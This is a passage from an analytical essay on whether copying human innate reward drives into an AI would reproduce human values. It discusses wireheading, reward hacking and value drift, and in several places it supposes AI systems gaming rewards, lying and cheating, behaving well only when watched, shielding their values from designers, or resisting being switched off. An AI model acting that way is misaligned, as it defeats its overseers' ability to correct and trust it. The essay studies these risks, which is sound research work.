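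The judgement that human values are worth copying is circular in another way, because we use those values to make it. Collman suspects that people tend to call "good" whatever works for them, partly because thinking so helps them. Philosophers make a more careful version of this point with an *evolutionary debunking argument*, which uses a value's evolutionary origin to question whether we have good grounds for holding it. For example, selection would have favoured people who felt that their own children mattered more than a stranger's, whether or not this is true, so the feeling is weak evidence that it is true. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments raise difficulties for stating the problem of aligning an AI with values, as well as for solving it.

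How much this matters depends on the designers' goal. If they would be content with an AI that shares the values people actually have, they can copy the bias towards one's own children along with the rest. But a faithful copy may have the wrong values from the start if they want an AI whose values are better justified than ours.

One way to avoid copying people's mistakes is to define the target differently. Yudkowsky proposes what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* criticizes this definition as rather hand-wavy and looks for another in the adaptations that people share. A related comment proposes counting as human values only what the great majority agree on because of their common inheritance. Such a definition would rank only some outcomes. It might put kindness above torture, for instance, but not determine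 how to balance individual freedom against social cohesion.

Definitions like these avoid the circularity because a person can fall short of them. For the same reason, a designer who adopts one can't simply claim that the human process has already hit the target. Suppose the target is what people would want after ideal reflection. No one has ever reflected ideally, so no one has observed this target, and we can't say how often the human process leads to it.

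### How far separate lives converge

The best independent evidence for repeatability would come from people who grew up separately but came to value the same things. Pope thinks that human learning converges on empathy with some consistency. As far as anyone knows, every society expects parents to look after their children, and people nearly everywhere make friends, grieve for them and resent being cheated. These similarities would be hard to explain if g were extremely sensitive to its inputs.

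Turner's billions of cases are worth less than they seem to be, though, because people in the same society share a language, customs and often a religion. A town in which everybody opposes slavery doesn't provide 10,000 separate demonstrations that human drives lead to opposing slavery. Statisticians have a formula for this. If any two members of a group resemble each other in some respect with correlation ρ, then for estimating what the generator produces in general, *n* of them are worth about

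n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

unrelated people. Take a culture of a million people and an invented correlation of 0.2. The million lives are then worth about five. A thousand such cultures, with no contact between them, would be worth about 5,000 lives, although they contained a billion people. That is still much better than the single case of human evolution, so Turner's comparison survives, but real cultures have borrowed from each other for thousands of years and the true number may be much lower.

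Some differences between people's innate rewards apparently matter much more than others. Turner notes that people who are born blind presumably lose many rewards that depend on sight, such as any that a smiling face would trigger, yet they don't seem less likely to care about others. This is an impression and not the result of a study, but it seems right. It suggests that people have several routes to caring about others, perhaps including voices and touch. People with psychopathic traits, however, care much less about others' suffering, even though they can be as intelligent as anybody else and grow up in the same families. An imperfect copy of R might therefore differ from the original in a way that matters a great deal.

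In a discussion of *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, one participant points out that children and chimpanzees show social concern without decades of training. If a behaviour appears early in childhood, it probably doesn't depend on much cultural detail, which makes it a better candidate for copying. Another participant replies that this covers only nearly universal kinds of helpfulness. A toddler handing over a dropped toy is quite different from an adult giving up power because keeping it would be unjust.

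The strongest convergence may therefore be on values that designers want less. One sceptic of the claim that humans care about each other says that most people care about a few others, less about most strangers, and hardly at all or even negatively about some groups. He adds that many people can be persuaded to harm those described to them as enemies. On this view, loyalty to one's own group is more reliable than concern for everyone, and history makes this hard to dismiss. A generator that reliably produced loyalty to friends but not concern for outsiders would be repeatable, but before building an AI with it, designers would want to be very sure whether the AI would treat humans as friends or as outsiders.

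Pope sees the variation between people as a reason for optimism. It shows that the human generator can produce much kinder people than the median, and that finding them takes little searching. To pick the kindest person out of 1,000, one needs only

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits

of selection, where one bit is enough to halve the field. If people had already reached the limit of how kind the process could make them, he argues, they would vary much less. Researchers who understood what makes the difference could perhaps go further than any human has.

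This is a fair point about what may be possible, but the calculation also applies to cruelty, since the cruellest person in 1,000 is also ten bits away. Designers would also need to recognize kindness reliably. If they used a questionnaire or a week of good behaviour, they might pick out people (or AIs) who were good at appearing kind. They would then be searching with a proxy again, which is the problem with selection that the reply was meant to avoid.

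### The three charges again

The reply answers the charge of infidelity, because copying the source of human values doesn't require the AI to want fitness. It applies only to drives that designers copy, not to drives they find by searching. Designers must also address Collman's worry about whom the AI will care about. But people's use of birth control alone is no reason to expect a faithful copy of human drives to lack human concerns.

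This reply only partly answers the charge of *unpredictability*. Unlike the aliens in the ice cream story, someone copying the source of human values can start from human lives, which are similar enough to support some predictions. A child will very probably come to love somebody and dislike pain. It is much harder to predict whether she will become a vegetarian or a nationalist, or how she would treat people who could do nothing for her. The reply doesn't remove this uncertainty, but it shows where to look for better evidence.

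The charge of instability remains, because even if a process regularly produces certain values, those values may not keep producing good conduct when circumstances change. In the discussion of *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, one critic suggests that human social values take the form they do, and stay stable through a life, only in conditions like those in which people evolved and live. Another of Turner and Pope's critics points out that people already use drugs to strengthen or dull their feelings for others, and expects that an AI could alter its own much more easily. The reply draws on billions of human lives, but all of them were lived in human bodies, none lasted much more than a century, and even the most powerful emperors depended on other people for food. So they can't show whether human values would keep producing good conduct in different conditions.

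## Whether learned values stray from innate rewards in the same way

Designers who copy human drives can ignore the gap between fitness and human values, because they don't want an AI that pursues fitness. The gap between innate reward and human values is harder to ignore, because it arises within each person's life, in the process the designers want to copy. Many people don't pursue what their brains would reward most strongly. A critic might therefore say that human values strayed twice, first from fitness and then from innate reward, and that the values of an AI with copied drives would stray from innate reward too.

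### Refusing reward

In 1953, a psychologist put an electrode into a rat's brain and let the rat send pulses through it by pulling a lever. According to The Conversation's *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure*, the rat kept returning to the lever and didn't seem to want to do anything else. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, uses the term *wireheading* for faking reward signals like this with electricity or drugs. He expects natural selection to work against it, since addicts who care more about their next hit than about food or sex are less likely to pass on their genes. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* says that animals in nature are well protected from hacking their own rewards. Presumably this is partly because they have no electrodes or purified drugs.

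Many people refuse addictive drugs. Byrnes writes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he mentions alcoholics who take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and opioid addicts who take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. These people change what their bodies reward to match what they value. Few people have had the chance to refuse a brain electrode, but many say they would, and healthy people rarely ask surgeons for one.

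### How reward can produce values that oppose it

Innate rewards were useful to hunter-gatherers because they led people to repeat actions such as eating an apple (Letrouit, 2023). This works as long as the reward makes the action more likely, even if the person doesn't want the reward itself.

Turner describes the process in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose you go for pizza with friends after work. The taste of the first bite releases reward in your brain, which then identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to it, a step called *credit assignment*. These might include "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". The reward makes such thoughts more likely to guide you in similar situations, so you become more inclined to see your friends and visit the shop. None of the thoughts was about reward, so you don't become more inclined to seek reward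 itself.

If you thought "this pizza will activate my reward circuitry" and then ate it, credit assignment would strengthen that thought, and after enough meals you might come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner sees this as a real path to wireheading, but he doesn't think it is the usual one. He compares asking why a learner wouldn't think about reward from the beginning to asking why a robot that tidies a blue room wouldn't think about the walls being blue. Reward and blue walls are both present when the robot tidies successfully, but the robot is mostly dealing with the rubbish in front of it.

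Some mathematical results seem to contradict Turner. They guarantee that certain learning algorithms will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, provided the algorithms keep learning about every option. Real learners don't meet this condition. They leave many options untried, because an animal that tried everything once would soon die. If the guarantee applied to people, Turner says, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually make you travel there to take it.

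A simplified version of the learning rule shows why this matters. Let Q be how good smoking seems to a woman who has never smoked, *r* the innate reward that a cigarette would give her, and α how quickly she learns. After each cigarette,

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Suppose that Q is −4 because she watched her uncle die of lung cancer, while *r* is 6 and α is 0.3. If she smokes only when Q is above zero, she won't smoke, so Q will stay at −4. She could read a textbook on nicotine and correctly predict how good a cigarette would feel without wanting one. But if friends talked her into smoking two, Q would rise to −1 and then to 1.1, and she would choose the third herself. Byrnes makes the same point by distinguishing the *value function*, the brain's learned estimate of how good a plan is, from the reward function. The brain uses the value function to judge a plan beforehand, and the reward function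 can correct that estimate only after the person has acted.

Q can be negative even if people's values ultimately come from innate reward, because R contains many different rewards, some of which count against smoking. A commenter asked Byrnes about a captured revolutionary who chooses to be tortured to death rather than reveal a secret. Byrnes replied that the pain is a reason to talk, but that the man's drive to be liked and admired is also part of R and may be stronger. According to Letrouit, the brain's more deliberate system for judging value can also adjust the reward signals that train its habits. So a person who refuses a drug is ignoring one innate reward, possibly because of others.

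Turner's argument has limits. In 2023 he added a note saying that the essay concerns methods that train a program's behaviour directly, without giving it a model of the world to plan with. Humans do plan with such a model, and one critic says that for them reward *is* the target. Another mentions obesity and fast food as a weak form of wireheading. Turner concedes in a footnote that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He also thinks some people care about reward for its own sake. The evidence from drugs therefore supports the modest claim that reward needn't become a person's main goal, though it is often one of the things people want.

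### Whether to call this misalignment

Turner and Collman agree that most people don't try to maximize innate reward, but disagree about what to call this. Turner calls it inner misalignment between a person and their own reward circuitry, which evaluates their behaviour and strengthens some of it. He thinks people would score highest on that evaluation by keeping the circuitry as active as possible, so anyone who refuses to wirehead is pursuing something else.

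Collman answers that no person or process was trying to get people to maximize these signals. Selection favoured reward circuits for the behaviour they produced, given how people actually responded to them. If our ancestors had paid less attention to sweetness, for example, selection might have made sweetness more rewarding to compensate. He thinks we should speak of misalignment only if we can say that a system would learn to maximize something under certain conditions and that it fails to do so under others. Human learning doesn't meet the first requirement.

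A parent who gives her son a sticker whenever he brushes his teeth wants him to brush, not to devote his life to stickers. If he loses interest in stickers but keeps brushing, he fails by the standard of collecting as many as possible, but the stickers have worked. Collman thinks innate rewards are like this. Turner could reply that the scheme still gives out stickers, and that it's useful to have a word for a boy who doesn't pursue them.

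In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx gave a third description, comparing rewards to perception. Light on the retina helps you judge how far away a tree is, but your judgement is about the tree, not your retina. Similarly, he suggests, the mind uses reward signals as evidence about how valuable things are. On this view, artificially produced reward is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and someone who refuses it has recognised that it is misleading. This explains the refusals well, but it assumes that the mind is trying to estimate some underlying value, which Turner's account doesn't require.

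Much of this dispute is about words, and Collman himself doubts that it matters much to the case for copying. But the choice of words affects what people are likely to infer. Someone who hears that humans are "inner misaligned" may take it as bad news, though here it means only that people love their friends and avoid heroin. A designer who wants human values should want misalignment in Turner's sense, because it is part of how those values form. On Collman's usage, human childhood involves no such failure, but it also isn't an example of successfully making a mind maximize a chosen reward.

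The gap between learned values and innate rewards is a problem for a designer who writes a new reward function and wants an AI to pursue exactly what it rewards. Byrnes, who also classes the refusal of drugs as inner misalignment, asks us to imagine being that designer. Taking naltrexone looks wise to the person who takes it, but if an AI edited its own rewards for similar reasons, its eventual behavior would be hard to predict. This concern also applies to someone copying human drives. People can change their own rewards only in very limited ways, because brain surgery is much harder than changing an AI's code.

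### What the learner meets first

Turner illustrates his view with a simple sugar circuit, which gives reward when a person is hungry and their taste buds send the right signal. If only lollipops set off the circuit while the person's values are forming, they will learn to like licking lollipops. If only chocolate sets it off, they will learn to like eating chocolate, and if only an electrical device that stimulates the taste buds does, they will learn to like electrical stimulation.

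In the earlier notation, R and L are the same in all three cases, but E differs and so does V. This is the best remaining argument against copying. It doesn't depend on fitness, and replying that the target is human values doesn't answer it, because the question is whether the copied process would produce those values. Even designers who had copied R and L perfectly would get the wrong result if the AI met the equivalent of the electrical device first.

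Human children almost never get to trigger their innate rewards directly before they have learned to care about other things. For most of history, sweetness came from milk, fruit and honey, and by the time anyone could stimulate their own brain, they already had other values. Parents also control some of the order in which children encounter rewards. In a footnote, Turner advises keeping cocaine away from children until they can understand the consequences of addiction. The billions of human lives that produced roughly human values therefore cover only a narrow range of environments. An AI might learn mostly from recordings and be able to inspect its own reward signals early on. A reward for other people's approval could lead it to value being honest or merely seeming honest, and Byrnes suspects that seeming honest is easier to learn.

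Turner doesn't think the process is so fragile. On the theory he shares with Pope, human values result from bargaining between many fairly simple brain circuits that favor different things. He asks you to imagine a version of yourself who grew up with the rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. He thinks the two of you would mostly get along and could agree to put rabbits in one part of the galaxy and spiders in another. This is plausible for tastes that can both be satisfied. But if someone else came to value the electrical device instead of friendship, it's not clear what you could bargain over with them, or why they would care whether you got your share.

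Continued learning can correct some early accidents. Byrnes describes a woman who has always loved jazz but becomes depressed, puts on a record, finds it no longer gives her pleasure and turns it off. Similarly, a child who likes lollipops can discover chocolate later. But the correction happens only if the learner tries the alternative, and a learner with foresight may avoid it, as the non-smoker does. Such avoidance is good if the early values were good, but if they weren't, the AI could use the same foresight to protect them from its designers.

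### Changed values and new means

Contraception, artificial sweeteners and pornography all let people enjoy an innate reward without the result that made it useful for fitness. People's values may have changed when these products arrived, or people may have wanted the same things as before and found new ways to get them. Only a change in what people wanted would be evidence that values are unstable.

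In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight scores how strongly people today pursue seven goals that plausibly helped our ancestors reproduce, with 10 meaning as strongly as in the past.

| Goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Food, warmth and other bodily needs | 9.5 |
| Avoiding violence and accidents | 9 |
| Having friends and family | 6 |
| Status and respect | 10 |
| Finding a partner | 8 |
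| Keeping a partner | 8 |
| Caring for children | 7 |

The average is about 8.2. He admits that he made the numbers up, but he thinks other people's scores would also be fairly high, and that the main failure was in the connection between these goals and fitness. Sperm donation, for example, serves none of the seven goals. Even if his scores are right, they don't distinguish a change in people's values from a change in how people pursue them. He gives friendship a low score partly because television can replace it, but a man who watches television every evening may want friends less than his grandfather did, or he may be lonely and tired.

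One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the person would endorse the substitute if they knew all the facts, including what it leaves out and how it will affect them. It helps to ask this about the person both before and after they started using the substitute.

| Before, knowing the facts | After, knowing the facts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept it | Accepts it | The same values, served by new means |
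| Would reject it | Rejects it but keeps using it | The same values, with reward pulling against them |
| Would reject it | Accepts it | Changed values |

If someone would have accepted the substitute but now rejects it, they may have changed their values or simply found out what it's like.

**Contraception** mostly belongs in the first row. Couples use it because they know it prevents pregnancy. People tried to avoid pregnancy long before they had reliable methods, so many of these couples' ancestors would probably have accepted the pill if someone had explained it to them. Some people want fewer children than their grandparents did, but something other than the pill may have changed their minds, such as the cost of housing or what their friends are doing.

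**Sweeteners** are also an easy case when the buyer wants the taste. One of dynomight's readers expects that most people would happily eat a sweet that tasted like M&Ms but had no calories. A hiker who needed energy would feel cheated if she found only diet drinks in her lunch. She would reject them because she wanted food, and her values wouldn't have changed either. Sugar is a better example of reward pulling against values. A man who wants to protect his health may know what a third doughnut will do to him, wish he wouldn't eat it, and eat it anyway.

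**Pornography** could belong in any of the three rows. Someone who wants sexual pleasure and knows they are watching a film may have no complaint. Another person may want a partner and be dismayed to notice that they have stopped looking for one. A third may have wanted a partner at twenty and would have been horrified then to hear that films would replace one, but at forty no longer minds. Only the third person's values have clearly changed. Finding out how common each case is would require research on actual users, not just a count of how many people watch pornography.

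The same reader of dynomight thinks people resist substitutes most strongly where other people are involved. We accept a pill that separates sex from having children, but a pill that gave us the feelings of parenthood without a child sounds deeply wrong. He expects people to be similarly horrified by the idea of AI friends, though he may be overestimating this, since some people already confide in chatbots. He suspects that humans have evolved a general aversion to artificial stimuli in the areas that matter most. Some birds, by contrast, neglect their own eggs to sit on an enormous fake one. The human aversion might instead be learned, as the non-smoker's is.

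Byrnes gives a more detailed example, in which someone offers pills to a mathematician who hopes to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. He guesses that her ambition comes from innate rewards for satisfying curiosity and for being admired. She would refuse a pill that gave her only a false memory of having proved it, or one that merely felt good, as cocaine does. But she might well take a pill that would lead her to make some other important discovery and be admired for it. This suggests that she values making important discoveries and being admired for them, rather than just proving this theorem or feeling good.

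Byrnes explains such refusals in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*. If he thinks the moon is wonderful and a villain threatens to blow it up, he won't make himself believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he judges that plan by his current values, which are about the moon itself. One reply is that people talk themselves into comforting beliefs all the time, such as that a failing marriage is fine or that a neglected parent prefers to be alone. They would often reject these beliefs if they knew all the facts, but they avoid finding out, which is part of the comfort.

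The test is weak when a substitute changes the person who judges it. Somebody who had spent a year connected to an electrode might sincerely endorse it, so it matters what they valued beforehand. We can ask this about one person, but it is much harder to ask about a whole society over several centuries. Collman's worry about circularity applies here too, because if nearly everyone took to some way of gaming rewards, later generations would probably regard it as normal and good.

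### Two dilemmas about change

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two related problems with letting, or not letting, an AI's values change. They apply to an AI with humanlike drives, and he thinks they also apply to humanity's future.

He calls the first "the visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose an AI develops gut reactions from labels of good or bad that part of it, such as its reward function, keeps giving to situations. If the reactions keep updating, the AI will eventually reach situations, perhaps through new technology, in which the labels no longer match what its designers intended. An AI that gets a good label whenever a patient smiles may learn to value a drug that makes patients smile. If the reactions stop updating, the AI will still learn new facts about the world, and its old reactions may no longer mean what they used to.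 For example, an AI that learned to dread a stopped heart when that always meant death might refuse to assist with heart surgery.

The second, "the value drift dilemma", concerns values such as the belief that torture is bad. Designers who don't fix some of these values in place can't predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. But fixing them rules out moral growth and may make the AI too brittle to cope with those changes. A designer in 1700 who fixed the moral views of the time would have preserved many that we now find appalling.

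Byrnes finds both options in each dilemma intuitively unacceptable. He once took this as a sign that the problem had no good solution, but he now thinks that was a mistake, because people would face the same dilemmas even if nobody ever built a powerful AI. He tentatively favors mostly allowing updating and drift, as human societies already do. He would also like the first powerful AI to help people decide what to do next before it deploys dramatic new technology. That would delay some of the changes in circumstances, but not all of them, since hard thinking about philosophy can upset someone's concepts without any new technology.

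He also hopes the AI would use foresight to preserve the values important to it. People already do this to some extent. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines a man partway through a long campaign to prevent nuclear war who turns down a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. But many people are glad their desires have changed over the decades and say they have become wiser. Byrnes mentions the cynical explanation that they are making the best of something they couldn't prevent.

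The dilemmas reflect a larger worry about people, which Byrnes sums up as "The arc of progress is long, but it bends towards reward hacking". *Reward hacking* means getting reward in ways that defeat its purpose. He presents the worry as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The optimist observes that people don't ruthlessly maximize pleasure, and that normal people wouldn't force others into a machine that gave them blissful illusions. The pessimist agrees about the short term, but expects that humans would eventually end up in something like that machine. An AI that wanted everyone to be blissful, but also wanted to respect social norms, could likewise change the norms little by little until they allowed it to make everyone blissful.

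The optimist replies that human culture changes without anyone in charge, so its drift is more like a random walk, whereas a single very powerful AI could see where its actions were leading. If the AI took pride in respecting people, it could notice that it was slowly changing their norms and object. The optimist adds that the strength of the AI's desire for others' pleasure is adjustable. This desire would overwhelm everything else at full strength and do nothing at almost zero, so some setting in between should have a useful effect without taking over. Byrnes concludes that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but he thinks it could still occur in practice and doesn't know what the right setting is.

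The comparison with a random walk seems too comforting, because a random walk has no preferred direction, while technology keeps making artificial rewards cheaper and more intense, and companies earn money by selling them. Dynomight likewise thinks that intelligence greatly increases people's ability to game their motives, but his reader notes that video games have become more and more addictive and still take over the lives of relatively few people. Foresight would help an AI that already cared about people keep caring about them, but it would be just as useful to an AI that had come to prefer the electrical device.

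## Exact, approximate and edited copies of human drives

Defenders of copying point to human lives as evidence of what human drives produce. This evidence is strongest when an AI's drives and circumstances are exactly like a person's. Each difference makes human lives a worse guide to what the AI will value.

Suppose that designers try to reproduce the human innate rewards, R. Let ε stand for the errors they make without meaning to, and Δ for the changes they make on purpose. The AI's values will be

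V′ = g(R + ε + Δ, L′, E′)

where L′ and E′ are the AI's learning process and surroundings. (The plus signs are shorthand, since R is a set of circuits and not a number.) In an exact copy, ε and Δ are zero, and L′ and E′ match a person's. In an approximate copy, ε isn't zero and the designers don't know what it is. In an edited copy, Δ isn't zero, but they know what it is because they chose it.

Human lives are about as good a guide to an exact copy of human drives as they are to babies born next year. The closest thing to an exact copy that researchers discuss is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. Byrnes warns in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that even emulations would share some of the dangers of other AIs, because they could become much more powerful than the people around them and invent technology that changes their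 circumstances. No human has lived in those conditions, so human lives are a guide only up to a point, even for a perfect copy.

People are approximate copies of one another, so the differences between them help designers judge how much copying errors matter. The earlier contrast between people born blind and people with psychopathic traits suggests that some errors are harmless and others are disastrous. But designers who don't know which errors they have made can't tell which group their AI resembles.

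Designers of an edited copy can at least look for people who already have something like the change they want. If they want an AI that is slow to anger, for example, they can study placid people. They have much less evidence about a change that takes the AI outside the human range, such as removing a drive that everyone has.

Any AI that people build in this way will have drives that are both approximate and edited copies of human ones. Byrnes still defends starting from human drives. He argues that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike AIs probably can too, and that if humans can't, we are doomed whatever we do. This argument is only about what is possible. Byrnes himself says that some people are helping and others are making things worse, so the fact that humans *can* do something doesn't make it likely that a particular humanlike AI will. The word "sufficiently"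 also leaves open how large ε and Δ can get before the argument no longer applies.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In Byrnes's scenario, researchers have built a powerful brain-like AGI that lies and cheats to get reward and doesn't care what happens to people. Other groups are at most a year or two behind. The researchers ask Byrnes what reward function to write instead. His answer starts from four human social drives, which differ in whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

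| | How the other person feels in general | How the other person feels about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy Reward*: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | *Approval Reward*: it feels good when they think well of you and bad when they don't |
| Enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: their suffering feels good | *Provocation Reward*: it feels good to upset them, so you pick fights |

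Sympathy Reward responds to the thought that a friend is feeling something. If you hear that a friend got the job she wanted, you feel some pleasure too, even if she isn't thinking about you.

Approval Reward fires most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes imagines talking to Zoe. If she seems pleased, he feels good, and he comes to want her to like him and what he is doing. The reward then spreads to similar situations, including when Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think. He suspects this happens thousands of times a day in most people and is why they take pride in following social norms when nobody is watching.

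An ordinary reward wouldn't have this effect. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following rules, and to break them when she is out of the room. He thinks Approval Reward works differently because it responds to a person's thoughts as well as their actions. A man who considers cheating a friend can feel ashamed before doing anything. Byrnes expects AIs based on reinforcement learning to lack such a reward unless programmers deliberately add it, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

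Neither drive would be safe on its own in a powerful AI. Byrnes thinks an AI with only Sympathy Reward would try to maximize pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. It might kill us all and fill the universe with something that feels more pleasure than we do. An AI that wanted only admiration might brainwash people into being its fans, then alter their brains so they could admire it more.

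Byrnes hopes that Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward would restrain each other. Approval Reward makes people want admiration, but also makes them proud of being a certain sort of person, such as one who respects what others want. An AI with that kind of pride might leave people alone if they preferred an ordinary life to a blissful one. But he finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to think through than those of Sympathy Reward, and their combined effects harder still.

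A lot depends on what the AI takes pride in. Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. Bob's friends might admire connoisseurs, or Bob might love wine, come to admire other people who love it, and then want to be like them. Byrnes prefers the second route, which starts from love of the thing itself. An AI that began by wanting a particular person's approval would probably learn to impress that person, whereas one that innately hated being confused might come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. Byrnes thinks he became scrupulously honest this way.

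It is uncertain whether such pride would survive a huge difference in power. Byrnes pictures somebody catching him when he is tempted to lie, but a sufficiently capable AI might know that nobody could catch it. But he also worries about lying to people who wouldn't mind, and he hardly worries about annoying people when he is confident that he is right. He concludes that his main motive is pride in being honest and correct, not fear, and that motives like this can survive an imbalance of power if the conditions are right. One person's introspection is weak evidence for this, especially since he has never had that kind of power over anyone.

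### Leaving out spite

Byrnes would leave out the two hostile drives. On his account, the same brain circuitry produces friendly or hostile rewards depending on whether it registers someone as a friend or an enemy, so a programmer could make it always register "friend". He thinks the AI could still stand up to a bully, because it would sympathize with the victims and could work out how to help them.

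But Byrnes worries that removing any major human emotion could interfere with the circuitry, which seems to depend on briefly simulating what another person feels. For example, an AI that had never felt spite might misjudge a spiteful person. He suggests that designers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find a workaround that has no counterpart in the brain.

Status-seeking shows a more general difficulty with editing. Byrnes lists it among the human traits that an AI probably shouldn't have, but he says it comes largely from Approval Reward, which is also the source of the pride and norm-following he wants to keep. Designers can delete a drive from R, but they can't delete only one of its consequences from V.

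Other changes would come from the way the AI is built. It needs an internal representation of human emotions for the rewards to respond to. Designers could give it emotions of its own and let it recognize them in others, as people do. Byrnes currently leans towards letting it watch a lot of video of people and then searching its network for the concepts of emotion it has formed. He expects video to be enough for Sympathy Reward but thinks Approval Reward would require live conversations in which people can judge the AI. Children learn to read their parents' faces very differently, so even an accurate copy of the reward might not have the same effect.

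These are among the reasons he warns against slavish copying. In such different circumstances, a designer may have to change the drives to get a similar result. For instance, a drive that makes a child crave company might have a quite different effect in an AI that holds a million conversations at once.

But editing weakens the reply to the argument from evolution. People who copy R unchanged can say that they want whatever human drives normally produce. People who edit R have chosen some values in advance, V\*, and are looking for a Δ such that

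g(R + Δ, L′, E′) ≈ V\*

Designers who edit human drives are again selecting drives to hit a target, as evolution did, and they can miss. They can think ahead, which selection couldn't, but the objection about unpredictability still applies because they need to know g well enough to foresee what their changes will do. Byrnes suggests human social instincts with "no spite, more truth-seeking", but no such AI exists yet, so his confidence in it has to come partly from theory.

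He seems aware of this. His next project is to use personality research to learn how the strengths of innate drives shape adults. He believes that people's personalities differ largely because their drives differ in strength. If he is right, designers could learn the effects of many small edits by studying existing differences among people. The evidence would still be hard to interpret. People with little spite may also be unusually fearful or have had gentle parents, and a change to one drive that is safe alone could be dangerous when combined with a change to another.

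### Whom the copy cares about

An AI could have a perfect copy of human concern for others and still apply it to the wrong creatures. Collman raised this objection when he imagined humans ending up as pets. People tend to favour their own families, nations and species, so an AI that faithfully copied this tendency might favour other AIs.

Whether this follows depends on how human drives pick out "one's own kind". Byrnes thinks people are born with rough detectors for other humans, which respond to faces, ways of walking, the sound of speech and soft touch. These detectors reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria. None of them works by comparing the other creature with oneself, so an AI with exact copies would respond to a crying child but not to a rack of computers. Collman's objection is therefore stronger against evolving social AIs from scratch than against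 copying human drives, since the evolved AIs' detectors would presumably pick out other AIs.

But learning can move the boundary in either direction. Some people care about flies and others don't, and someone who thinks of bees as little machines may change their mind after reading an essay or seeing that their friends care. Byrnes also speculates that adults in the Near East reacted to realistic statues as if they were alive until some time between about 1300 and 800 BC. Mesopotamians fed their idols, dressed them and took them to visit other idols. If the same innate detectors can produce such different attitudes, an AI that spent most of its time working with other AIs might well come to care about them.

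Byrnes worries that an AI might care too narrowly, and be as indifferent to humans as most of us are to bacteria, or too widely, and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Another problem is that people partly choose whom to empathize with, because looking away is often more comfortable. An AI that shared human suffering might likewise learn to stop thinking of the sufferers as people.

He proposes editing the detectors. Software can already recognize human faces and speech, and he would tune the AI to care about people in particular. It would then treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to. Designers could also use video to choose whose approval the AI wanted, a choice parents can't make for their teenagers.

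A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post doubts that wanting approval would be enough, because an AI might see us the way we see birds. We can often tell what birds like and dislike, but we don't seek their approval of our lunch. Byrnes replies that programmers would have many settings to adjust, including some that no brain has, and that answering the question would take a much more detailed plan. This is reasonable, but it implies that evidence about humans won't settle the matter.

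Another, more worrying comment comes from someone who says they replaced the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional one they chose. They say they then began to feel proud of selfish acts, as they almost never had before, and that the deaths of loved ones have barely affected them since. This is a single anonymous report and may be inaccurate. If it is true, a learner can redirect Approval Reward just by thinking, without altering the circuitry, and an AI could do the same however carefully its designers had chosen whom it should admire.

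Roger Dearnaley, who would base the definition of human values on evolutionary psychology, has a different objection, which is that evolution doesn't produce creatures whose only ultimate goal is someone else's welfare. Most people believe that humans have a right not to be killed, and they feel this especially strongly about themselves. A faithful copy would feel the same way about being switched off. Dearnaley thinks people can form alliances with humanlike agents of roughly their own ability. He expects that the best likely outcome with much more capable ones is that we become domesticated animals.

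His solution is to build an AI that wants only human well-being and would turn down rights of its own. He compares it to a saint and says that evolution couldn't produce it but engineers might. In the notation above, this is a very large Δ. It would remove the danger he describes, but it would also make the AI very unlike any person who has ever lived, so human lives would be much weaker evidence about whether it would work. Byrnes's edits are smaller, so more of that evidence still applies, but they leave more room for self-interest, which could come back with Approval Reward or because an AI needs to survive to do anything it cares about.

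### How much error is tolerable

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a mind very different from a human one would acquire human values, so they reject the idea of raising an AI like a child. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, on the website for their book, they cite the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man", which failed because human nature persisted. They add that training an AI to imitate people doesn't give it their traits, just as imitating a drunk person doesn't make it drunk.

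The Soviet example partly supports copying R, though, because it suggests that human drives lead to recognizably human values even when a government tries hard to prevent it. The example is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to edit people's natural selfishness out of the result.

Turner thinks the process can tolerate a fair amount of error, as in his example of a version of you who prefers spiders to small fluffy animals. He believes human values come from bargaining between parts of the brain, so the result should still be acceptable when some parts are a little stronger or weaker than usual. If human values were instead one very complicated formula, an AI would have to get it exactly right.

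A simple calculation shows when this could be true. Suppose people care about friendship, music and freedom with weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and a flawed copy has weights of 0.32, 0.38 and 0.30. Suppose also that each good has diminishing returns, so that the AI maximizes

U = Σ wᵢ ln xᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight on each good and xᵢ is the share of resources it receives. The best choice is then to give each good a share equal to its weight. The AI spends 32 percent on friendship, 38 percent on music and 30 percent on freedom. By people's own weights, this is only as bad as losing about 2 percent of all resources.

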